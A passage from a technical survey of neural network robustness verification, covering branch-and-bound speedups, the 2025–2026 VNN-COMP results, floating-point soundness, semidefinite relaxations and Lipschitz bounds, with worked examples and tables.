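Let z_0 be the input to a first-layer neuron at the centre of the box, and let s be the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Over a box of radius ε, the input ranges from z_0 − εs to z_0 + εs, so the neuron is unstable exactly when |z_0| < εs. If the neuron is connected to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and its weights average 0.02 in absolute value, s is about 61. The input can then move by 0.48 in either direction at ε = 2/255 and by 1.93 at ε = 8/255, so such a neuron with |z_0| between 0.48 and 1.93 is stable at the smaller radius but unstable at the larger one.

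The effect compounds in deeper layers because an unstable neuron passes on a wider range of values, which widens the ranges of the neurons it feeds. The verifier also must use computed values of l and u rather than the true extremes. If the computed range is too wide, the verifier treats a stable neuron as unstable.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, since it rewards correct answers on the training data and neither keeps s small nor moves z_0 away from zero. Training methods that penalize wide output bounds encourage both, but they reduce accuracy somewhat. CORA, one of the 2026 benchmarks, includes the same fully connected architecture trained in three ways, two of which aim to make verification easier.

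### What cutting planes and clipping save

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that rules out some solutions of the relaxation without ruling out any real counterexample. Suppose a search has shown that no counterexample has both h_1 and h_2 on. Then the binary variables of any counterexample satisfy a_1 + a_2 ≤ 1. The relaxation alone would allow a_1 = a_2 = 0.8, but the new inequality forbids it in every other part of the tree. BICCOS, a method in the α,β-CROWN verifier, derives such cuts from subproblems it has already closed.

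*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to shrink the input region itself. A failed bound still limits where a counterexample could be. In the example, the first bound was x_1 + x_2/2 + 0.75, so a counterexample must satisfy x_1 + x_2/2 ≥ 0.25. Since x_2 is at most 0.3, x_1 must be at least 0.1, and since x_1 is at most 0.3, x_2 must be at least −0.1. Clipping the box to these limits leaves about 22% of its area.

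On the smaller box, the input to h_1 is never negative, so h_1 is now stable. The ranges of the other two neurons also shrink, and recomputing the bound lowers it from 1.2 to 1.03. A second round of clipping restricts x_1 to between 0.28 and 0.3, and x_2 to between 0.269 and 0.3. On this box, the score of A is at most 0.94, which completes the proof without splitting on any neuron.

Recomputing all the intermediate ranges by full bound propagation would be too slow in a large search. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report that it can take 10 seconds per subproblem for one network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, while reusing the stored linear bounds on the clipped box takes 0.3 seconds. They call this reuse "relaxed clipping". In "complete clipping", the verifier also uses the linear conditions directly to tighten the range of each selected neuron.

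The savings vary widely between benchmarks, and solving fewer subproblems does not always take less time. The table compares α,β-CROWN without clipping and with complete clipping on problems it solves by splitting the input box.

| Benchmark | Subproblems before | Subproblems after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
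| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Networks for computer systems (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On the first benchmark, clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but reduced the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On the third, complete clipping nearly doubled the time, while relaxed clipping cut it to about 1,200 seconds. The gain was clearest on a harder drone problem, which the verifier had not finished after three days without clipping. It solved the problem in 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems with relaxed clipping, and in 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping.

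On image classifiers, where the search splits neurons, the gains were smaller. The table shows how many properties each version proved on four benchmarks. The last column shows the upper limit the paper lists for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | No cuts or clipping | Cuts (BICCOS) | Cuts and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
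| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

High input dimension is one likely reason. To limit one coordinate, relaxed clipping sets all the others to their most favourable values. With two inputs this leaves little slack, but with 3,072 it usually leaves so much that the original limits don't tighten.

Exponential growth can also cancel these savings. If each extra unstable neuron doubles the tree, a 27-fold reduction, the largest in the table of subproblems, offsets fewer than five of them. The 58-hour run processed about 12,500 subproblems per second. At that rate, 2^40 subproblems would take 2.8 years and 2^50 about 2,800 years.

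### From 300 neurons to 100,000

Reluplex's main test in 2017 was on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. According to Katz and colleagues, these were ten times larger than any networks that earlier methods could analyse. Verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some instances never finished.

Two years later, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019), by Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, reported exact results on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. This 300-fold increase in scale depended on most of those ReLUs being stable over the regions in question. Stable ReLUs need no binary variables, so the search involved only the small remainder. Exact verification could have been infeasible for the same networks at a larger radius, or for networks of the same size with ordinary training.

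In the 2026 competition, the entrant SuperSimple ran only an attack and then bound propagation, with no search. It solved 149 of 150 instances on malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but only 92 of 186 on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters. The ACAS Xu networks needed a search because their properties cover large regions of the input space.

### The state of the art in 2026

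Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which nominally total at most six hours. Teams choose between cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen teams chose one with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an Nvidia A10G GPU, and the other three chose one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

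α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,813.6 and 1,725.5 points. For comparison, SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, 544 of them with proofs. Search accounts for much of the difference, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and produced results on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks.

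The averages conceal a sharp contrast between small control networks and large image models. These are the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control safety certificates (Cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | About 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
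| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The published totals do not distinguish timeouts from crashes and "unknown" answers. Like the transformer benchmark, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out the cases that plain bound propagation can prove. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1.

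In the experiment with narrower and wider convolutional networks, verification timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. The experiment's designer then built a competition benchmark of 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

Another benchmark uses the translation from 3SAT used to prove that verification is NP-hard. It encodes 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer. Given about 100 seconds per formula, four tools solved all 100, so a good search can solve random formulas of this size.

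Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported results for seven tools, and α,β-CROWN again ranked first. On CIFAR-100 it solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. It solved 175 and then 177 on TinyImageNet, and 125 and then 123 on the vision transformers. It solved every instance of ACAS Xu and VGG16 in both years. The test instances change from year to year on many benchmarks, so differences of two or three mean little. The CIFAR-100 gain is substantial, but the transformer results have not improved.

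Older problems such as ACAS Xu have become much easier to verify. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, and PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in less than three seconds. Faster hardware explains part of this, but the methods have also changed.

None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programs. Most entrants combine quickly computed linear bounds, or geometric shapes that enclose all possible outputs, with some form of splitting, and several call a linear or mixed-integer solver for smaller problems. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organizers did in 2025, that bound propagation on GPUs inside branch and bound performs best. Researchers have built branch and bound on semidefinite bounds, but nobody entered such a tool.

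### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get different scores from the same network and input.

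This creates two risks. First, the verifier's calculations also round, so a computed upper bound can fall slightly below the true maximum. A tool can prevent this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, and PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound in floating point when it runs on a CPU. Second, the deployed network does not compute exactly the function in the proof, so a property proved with a margin of only 10^−7 could fail in practice. The three-neuron example holds with a margin of 0.1, far more than rounding could change in so small a network.

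External solvers add their own errors. Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers came from Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed on problems that should have had one, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

Rounding affected the scores in 2025. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19. Some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on the organizers' machine, so the organizers published two rankings. NNV won the benchmark with 1,900 points under the rule that required an exact violation, but its score fell to −1,140 when an error of one millionth was allowed, because 19 of its proofs then counted as wrong. NNV's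 entry included a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain many of these false proofs.

Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed region. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot overrule a proof, so two tools can both score on the same instance with opposite answers.

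This makes the results reproducible, but the reference software also rounds, so it does not settle which answer is correct in real arithmetic. The rules also require only counterexamples to be checked. A tool can report a proof without supplying evidence, and it is penalized for a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check.

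## Semidefinite relaxations for checking one input at a time

A semidefinite relaxation bounds the worst-case margin around an input without splitting any neuron into cases. It replaces the search over cases with a single convex problem, which a solver can finish in time polynomial in the network's size rather than exponential. The method is sound but incomplete. Its bounds are often much tighter than those of the linear relaxation, especially on networks not trained for verification. However, the polynomial's degree is high, which has limited the method to small networks.

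### From one neuron to one matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It starts from the same rewriting of a ReLU as in the two-neuron example. For a neuron with input y and output z, the three conditions are:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The last condition makes z equal to either 0 or y, and the two inequalities select the larger. Bounds on the input can also be written as a quadratic constraint. If y lies between l and u, then (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to y² ≤ (l + u)y − lu.

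Multiplying every pair from the list 1, y, z gives a 3 × 3 matrix P. Write P[yz] for the entry that stands for the product yz, and similarly for the others. All the conditions are now linear in the entries of P:

P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[y], P[z²] = P[yz], P[y²] ≤ (l + u)P[y] − lu.

Requiring P to have rank one would make the allowed set non-convex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The relaxation therefore keeps only the condition that P has no negative eigenvalues. In a full network, each y is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it needs no row of its own. P has one row for the constant 1, d rows for the inputs and n rows for the hidden neurons.

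The relaxed P has no negative eigenvalues and a 1 in the corner, and any such matrix is a table of average products for some random collection of neuron values. The relaxation therefore allows fictitious neuron values that satisfy z(z − y) = 0 on average, even if none of them satisfies it individually.

### What the coupling keeps

In the earlier two-neuron network, h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2). If both inputs range from −ε to ε, the true maximum of h_1 + h_2 is 2ε, but the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3ε. It reaches this bound at the input (ε, 0), where it allows each neuron to output 1.5ε instead of ε.

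The semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. Its optimal P corresponds to a collection in which x_1 is always ε, while x_2 is ε half the time and −ε the other half. The correct outputs of h_1 in the two cases are 2ε and 0, which average ε. The relaxation allows 1.71ε and 0.71ε, which average 1.21ε, because the errors in the product condition, −0.5ε² and 0.5ε², cancel. The same happens for h_2.

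The semidefinite bound is tighter than the linear one because the two neurons share their inputs. Both overestimates depend on the spread in x_2, which the condition P[x_2²] ≤ ε² limits. Since class B scores 1, the prediction is safe for ε below 0.5. The linear relaxation proves this up to 0.333 and the semidefinite one up to 0.414. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights, the semidefinite bound is tighter by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension.

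For a single neuron, the linear relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. Suppose y lies between −4 and 0, so the neuron is always off. The straight line then forces z = 0, but the semidefinite conditions allow an average output of 0.5 when the average input is −1. The effect also appears in trained networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) tested a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with d = 784. At radii from 0.03 to 0.04, the original semidefinite program verified fewer images than the linear program and took longer. Adding the straight line to the semidefinite program as a condition on each neuron gives a bound at least as tight as either program's.

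Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the relaxation is exact for the related problem of finding the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the neurons' outputs within a distance ρ of a target. For a single neuron with input −1 and target output 1, the relaxation is exact if ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. Zhang proved it is also exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions, but found it is usually loose for several layers.

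### Where the memory and time go

P has (1 + d + n)² entries. When n is much larger than d and each entry takes 8 bytes, one copy needs 0.8 GB for 10,000 neurons and 8 TB for a million. Solvers keep several matrices of this size.

The standard high-precision solver is an interior-point method. It starts from a P whose eigenvalues are all positive and adds to the objective a penalty that grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero. At each step it linearizes the optimality conditions, solves the resulting equations, updates P and weakens the penalty. A few dozen steps are usually enough.

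Solving linear equations takes most of the computation and memory. If the program has k linear conditions, each step requires solving k equations in k unknowns, which takes about k³/3 operations and requires storing k² numbers. The exponents quoted for these methods therefore depend on how k grows with n.

| Number of conditions | Storage grows as | Solving time grows as | Storage at n = 10,000 | Operations per step at n = 10,000 |
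|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4n | n² | n³ | 13 GB | 2 × 10^13 |
| k = n²/2 | n⁴ | n⁶ | 20 million GB | 4 × 10^22 |

At a trillion operations per second, solving the equations takes about 21 seconds in the first row and 1,300 years in the second. Setting up the equations takes additional time, which can grow in proportion to n⁴ if k is proportional to n and the solver ignores the structure of the conditions.

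*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives the larger exponents, n⁶ for time and n⁴ for memory, and puts the memory for 10,000 neurons at about 10 petabytes. That is half the figure in the table, as it would be if the solver stored only half of the symmetric system. These exponents apply if the solver treats every entry of P as a separate unknown, or if the program has conditions on most of the individual entries. The original formulation needs only about four conditions per neuron, so a solver that exploits this can use far less time and memory.

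Measured times fall between the two extremes. Batten and colleagues timed the original program on MNIST networks with eight hidden layers. It took an average of 2,386 seconds per image with 100 neurons per layer and 19,698 seconds with 200. The side of P grew by a factor of 1.5 and the time by a factor of 8.3. That is more than the fourth power of 1.5 (5.1) and less than the sixth (11.6). Each average covers only three images, so the comparison does not determine an exponent.

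The computation repeats for every image and every rival class. MNIST has ten classes, so one image can require nine programs. At the measured rates, verifying its 10,000 test images would take nine months on the narrower network and more than six years on the wider one. Researchers therefore usually report verified accuracy on a sample of 100 to 500 images.

### Why solvers fail on deep networks

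Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues found that solvers can fail on deep networks even when P is small (*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, 2025). An interior-point method needs at least one allowed P whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive, a condition called strict feasibility. Without it, the set of allowed P is flat in some direction, like a sheet of paper in three-dimensional space, and has no interior for the solver to move through.

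The solver also loses its stopping test. It normally stops when the best value it has found nearly matches a bound from the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each condition. The original and dual problems have the same optimal value if both are strictly feasible. Otherwise, a gap may remain however long the solver runs, and rounding errors can produce wrong answers.

Strict feasibility can disappear when a neuron is always off. If the bounds on its output are both zero, the program requires P[z²] ≤ 0. A matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a zero on its diagonal must have a zero eigenvalue, so no strictly feasible P exists. A verifier can delete the neurons that bound propagation proves are always off, as Ueda and colleagues did. But a neuron whose output stays below a small number u causes nearly the same problem, because the conditions then force P[z²], and with it the smallest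 eigenvalue of P, to be at most u², which is one millionth when u = 0.001.

Ueda and colleagues also proved a limit that depends on the weights. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all small, its diagonal entry is small in every allowed P, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of P small too. The most restrictive neuron in the network sets the limit, so an extra layer can lower it but never raise it. The theorem does not give the rate at which the limit falls as layers are added.

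To measure it, they trained networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, and computed the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue. They used 512-bit arithmetic to keep rounding errors small. This value averaged about 2 × 10^−5 with two hidden layers and 4 × 10^−9 with eight, and was indistinguishable from zero with ten. The solver finished 98% of these problems at eight hidden layers, 18% at ten and none at sixteen.

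They then tried five repairs on full-size MNIST images, using ordinary precision. Two ways of rescaling the problem made little difference, and neither did a relaxation based on the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The other two repairs were to allow an error of 0.01 in the product condition, and to remove the bounds on all hidden neurons while keeping those on the inputs. The table shows how often the solver converged.

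| Hidden layers | Original program | Layer-wise program | Error of 0.01 allowed | Hidden-neuron bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The deepest of these networks has only 320 hidden neurons, so the failures cannot be due to a lack of memory. Even when a repaired program converges, its bound can be too loose to prove robustness. Allowing an error in the product condition loosened the program's bound considerably. Removing the bounds on hidden neurons loosened it only slightly, but Ueda and colleagues could measure this only on problems that every method solved, which excludes nearly all the deep networks.

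Their conclusion that these bounds do more harm than good conflicts with other results. Dathathri and colleagues found that, on three small networks, tightening crude bounds on the hidden neurons nearly closed the gap between verified accuracy and the limit set by attacks. The bounds may matter more in networks with layers wider than 20 neurons.

It is also unclear how many networks from earlier studies have this problem. Ueda and colleagues tested four, with one problem each, and reported that none of the problems was strictly feasible. But two of the two-layer networks had smallest eigenvalues of 1.1 × 10^−4 and 5.3 × 10^−5, larger than the average at which their solver had succeeded 98% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the nine-layer network, where the computed value was negative.

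Facial reduction, an established remedy, rewrites the program in fewer dimensions so that the flat set has an interior. It requires solving more semidefinite programs, which can also have numerical problems. Ueda and colleagues did not try it.

### Splitting the matrix by layer

Most entries of P appear in no condition except the requirement that the full matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Each ReLU links a neuron only to the layer before it, so no other condition contains, for example, the product of a neuron in layer 1 with one in layer 4.

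Batten and colleagues used chordal decomposition to remove the entries of P that the program doesn't use. The technique represents P as a graph, with a point for each row and a line between two points wherever the program uses the corresponding entry. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line joining two points that aren't next to each other on the loop. For a chordal graph, a theorem guarantees that if no fully connected block has a negative eigenvalue, the missing entries can be filled in without creating one. In a feed-forward network, each block covers two consecutive layers, so m − 1 smaller matrices can replace P without changing the bound.

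For a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, one matrix of side 1,585 becomes one of side 885 and seven of side 201. The total number of entries falls from 2.5 million to 1.1 million. The saving increases with depth because the number of entries now grows linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically.

Using several matrices adds new conditions, because each hidden layer except the last belongs to two matrices, which must agree on every product of two neurons in that layer. This takes about w²/2 equations per shared layer, or about 5,000 for w = 100 and 500,000 for w = 1,000. A solver that stored the equations for one shared layer of 1,000 neurons in full would need 2 TB. This memory grows with the fourth power of the layer's width instead of the fourth power of the total number of neurons. Batten and colleagues reduced the problem by merging some blocks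 and deleting neurons that are always off. They also tested a version that drops most of the agreement conditions. On the network with eight hidden layers of 100, it took 39 seconds per image instead of 470, but verified accuracy fell from 35% to 18%, no better than the linear program.

### Adding cuts

The layer-wise program still constrains many entries of P only loosely. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) tightens it by multiplying inequalities that already hold. If z ≥ l and x ≤ u, then (z − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. Expanding the product gives uz − zx − lu + lx ≥ 0, which is linear once P[zx] replaces zx.

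Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons allow 49,800 such cuts, so adding them all would bring back the heavy computation that a large k requires. Lan and colleagues used only cuts that link neurons in different layers, prioritized the pairs joined by the largest weights, and stopped at 20%. In tests on small random networks, the first 20% provided most of the improvement.

The table shows verified accuracy on MNIST networks, with the times Batten and colleagues measured. The attack limit is the share of images for which projected gradient descent found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier can exceed it.

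| Network | Attack limit | Linear program | Layer-wise program | Layer-wise with cuts | Original program, time per image | Layer-wise program, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adversarially trained network | 94% | 65% | 91% | 94% | 3,974 s | 160 s |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 91% | 21% | 75% | 90% | 2,456 s | 545 s |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 86% | 18% | 35% | 70% | 2,386 s | 470 s |
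| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 96% | 30% | 92% | Not tested | 16,030 s | 2,133 s |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 | 91% | 27% | 42% | Not tested | 19,698 s | 1,874 s |

Cuts doubled the verified accuracy on the network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, but Lan and colleagues needed three hours per image to check that network. On their machine, the cuts increased the time by about half. Their times are not comparable with those of Batten and colleagues because their implementation lacked some of the optimizations Batten and colleagues used.

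The largest network they verified has seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or 7,168 neurons, which they round up to about 10,000. They proved robustness for 82% of images at a radius of 0.1, taking 5,883 seconds per image, while the original semidefinite program and the linear program verified none. This is weaker evidence of scaling than it appears, because the network had been trained specifically to make bound propagation succeed, and the simplest form of bound propagation, which tracks only an interval for each neuron, had already verified 80%.

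Branch and bound could close the remaining gap, and Lan published a version with semidefinite bounds in 2023, but each subproblem is slow to solve. Three hours per image over nine rival classes is about 1,200 seconds per program, so a tree of a thousand subproblems would take about two weeks. The largest bound-propagation searches process thousands of subproblems per second. However, a search with tighter bounds needs fewer splits, and Boyer and colleagues point out that the programs would be smaller deeper in the tree, where more neurons are stable.

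### Stopping early with a valid bound

Verification requires only a guaranteed bound, not the exact solution of a semidefinite program. The dual problem provides such a bound at every stage of the calculation.

The two-neuron network shows why. For every real input, the products h_1(h_1 − x_1 − x_2) and h_2(h_2 − x_1 + x_2) are zero. Subtracting them from the score of A, with any multiplier λ, therefore changes nothing:

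h_1 + h_2 = h_1 + h_2 − λ[h_1(h_1 − x_1 − x_2) + h_2(h_2 − x_1 + x_2)].

Now maximize the right-hand side over all values of h_1 and h_2, including those the network could never produce, and over all inputs in the box. The result cannot be smaller than the true maximum. For any λ > 0, it equals

ε + 1/(2λ) + λε².

A poor multiplier still gives a valid bound, though a looser one. At ε = 0.4, the multiplier λ = 1 gives 1.06, which is inconclusive because the proof needs a bound below 1. The best multiplier, about 1.77, gives 0.966, but λ = 1.5 is enough to complete the proof, with a bound of 0.973.

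Dathathri and colleagues built a solver on this principle. For a full network, the expression to maximize is a constant plus ½vᵀMv, where v contains a 1 and the values of all d inputs and n neurons, and M depends on the multipliers. Maximizing this exactly over a box is hard in general, so the solver bounds it using the largest eigenvalue of M. If every value is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the squared length of v is at most 1 + d + n. If the largest eigenvalue is positive, vᵀMv is then at most 1 + d + n times that eigenvalue. The resulting bound is valid for any nonnegative multipliers, and adding another multiplier for each entry of v tightens it.

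The solver multiplies M by vectors without ever storing M, so memory grows linearly with the number of neurons. Each multiplication takes about as much work as a few forward and backward passes through the network. On a large convolutional network, an iterative method estimates the eigenvalue in about 0.2 seconds per step. An underestimate could make the bound invalid, so the final certificate uses a full eigenvalue calculation, which takes about five minutes.

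The method made it possible to verify much larger networks. On a convolutional MNIST network with about 10,000 activations, it raised verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 0.4% with the linear relaxation to 87.8%, against an upper bound of 95.2% from attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verified accuracy rose from 5.8% to 39.6% for a network of the same size and from 2.2% to 32.8% for one with about 20,000 activations. The upper bounds from attacks were 53.0% and 64.0%, so the gap between verified accuracy and the upper bound was much wider for the larger network. In preliminary tests, this gap widened further as networks grew.

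Semidefinite programs can also check quadratic properties, which linear programs must first approximate. Dathathri and colleagues used one to bound the squared reconstruction error of a network that generates images, and verified the network for perturbations about 50 times larger than interval bounds allowed.

The method's main drawbacks are its running time and reliability. Verifying the convolutional networks took up to three hours per problem on a 2016-era P100 GPU. The method also has no firm test for whether it has reached the optimum, so when it fails to verify an input, the cause may be a loose relaxation or poorly optimized multipliers. Batten and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings. When they ran it on the four deep MNIST networks in the table above, it verified no images within its iteration limit. Ueda and colleagues expect the loss of strict feasibility to affect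 such methods even more than interior-point solvers, though they did not test this. Losing strict feasibility could slow or prevent convergence, but the bounds would still be valid because they do not depend on it.

### One program for all rival classes

Boyer and colleagues avoid solving a separate program for each rival class. They add a variable β_j for each rival class j, equal to 0 or 1, and require exactly one of these variables to equal 1, which selects that rival. The program minimizes the true class's score minus the selected rival's score, so a single minimization covers every rival. The condition that β_j is 0 or 1 is equivalent to β_j² = β_j, which the relaxation treats like the other product conditions.

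Boyer and colleagues also delete stable active neurons, which are always on. Such a neuron's output equals its input, so a linear formula in earlier neurons can replace it. The substitution creates products between neurons in non-adjacent layers, which the layer-wise matrices do not contain. They replace these products with linear bounds, which makes the matrices smaller but the relaxation looser. When stable active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by at least 1.5 to 1, this pruning cut their program's running time by more than 60%.

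| Network | Rival classes | One program: verified, time per image | Layer-wise program for each rival: verified, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 9 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer | 9 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | Timed on one image, 72,136 s |

With ten classes, solving a separate layer-wise program for each rival class is still much faster than solving the combined program, and on the narrower network it also verifies more images. The combined program was about 35 times faster than the single layer-wise run when there were a hundred classes. The CIFAR-100 test was easy in other respects. Its radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

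### The 10,000-neuron threshold

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged that semidefinite relaxations "remain computationally prohibitive for networks with more than 10 thousand neurons". This is one sentence in their survey of related work, and it cites the solver of Dathathri and colleagues and a 2023 method by Chiu and Richard Zhang that stores P in low-rank form. They report no experiment that tests the threshold.

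The figure of 10,000 is best read as a rough practical limit, since the mathematics does not change at that size. Dathathri and colleagues had already obtained useful bounds at about 20,000 activations, but each problem took hours, and they could not verify half of the potentially robust images. The largest interior-point result described here, on 7,168 neurons, took more than an hour and a half per image. Boyer and colleagues expect new GPU solvers to reduce the running times.

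Faster solvers would not necessarily make the bounds tight enough. On small networks, Dathathri and colleagues found that their bounds were only slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver, so most of the remaining gap came from the relaxation itself. Chiu and colleagues add that semidefinite programs require too much computation to find the ranges of the hidden neurons. Verifiers take those ranges from methods that need less computation, and in deep networks the semidefinite bound is effective only if the ranges are tight.

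## Combettes and Pesquet's bounds and what they cost to compute

Local verifiers have to start again for every image, whereas a bound on the Lipschitz constant takes one calculation per network. The margin condition then gives a certified radius at any input, but the product bound is usually too large for that radius to be useful. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) derives two tighter bounds, the norm-sum bound θ and the diagonal bound ϑ. A recursion in the paper makes θ practical to compute even for deep networks, although later papers often describe the method as exponential in the number of layers. The time needed to compute ϑ does grow exponentially, but with the number of neurons.

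### Why the product bound is loose

The product bound assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most, but these directions need not line up in a network.

Suppose W_1 doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while W_2 halves the first and doubles the second. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W_2W_1 is the identity, and a ReLU between the two matrices only replaces negative coordinates with zero, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If a network alternates W_1 and W_2 for ten layers, its Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the product bound is 1,024.

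A better bound has to use norms of products, such as ‖W_2W_1‖, because these depend on how the matrices interact. But a ReLU separates each matrix from the next, so the matrices do not simply multiply.

### The ReLU as an average

For any number t,

max(0, t) = ½t + ½|t|.

The two halves add up to t when t is positive and cancel when t is negative. The first half is linear, so the matrices on either side of it multiply directly. The second half is nonlinear, but it never moves two points further apart.

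Combettes and Pesquet use a general version of this idea. An averaged operator is a map of the form

R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and Q is nonexpansive, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The ReLU has α = 1/2, with the absolute value as Q. The smaller α is, the closer the map is to the identity. Most common activation functions fit this form:

| Activation | α |
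|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with slope s for negative inputs | (1 − s)/2 |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus, average pooling | 0.5 |
| ELiSH, scaled by 10/11 | About 0.536 |
| Swish, scaled by 10/11 | About 0.546 |
| Gaussian | About 0.93 |
| Absolute value, sine, max-pooling | 1 |

### Deriving the norm-sum bound

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a short proof of the bound. Take a ReLU network with m = 3. On each of its linear pieces, the gradient is

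W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1,

where D_1 and D_2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that this gradient takes anywhere.

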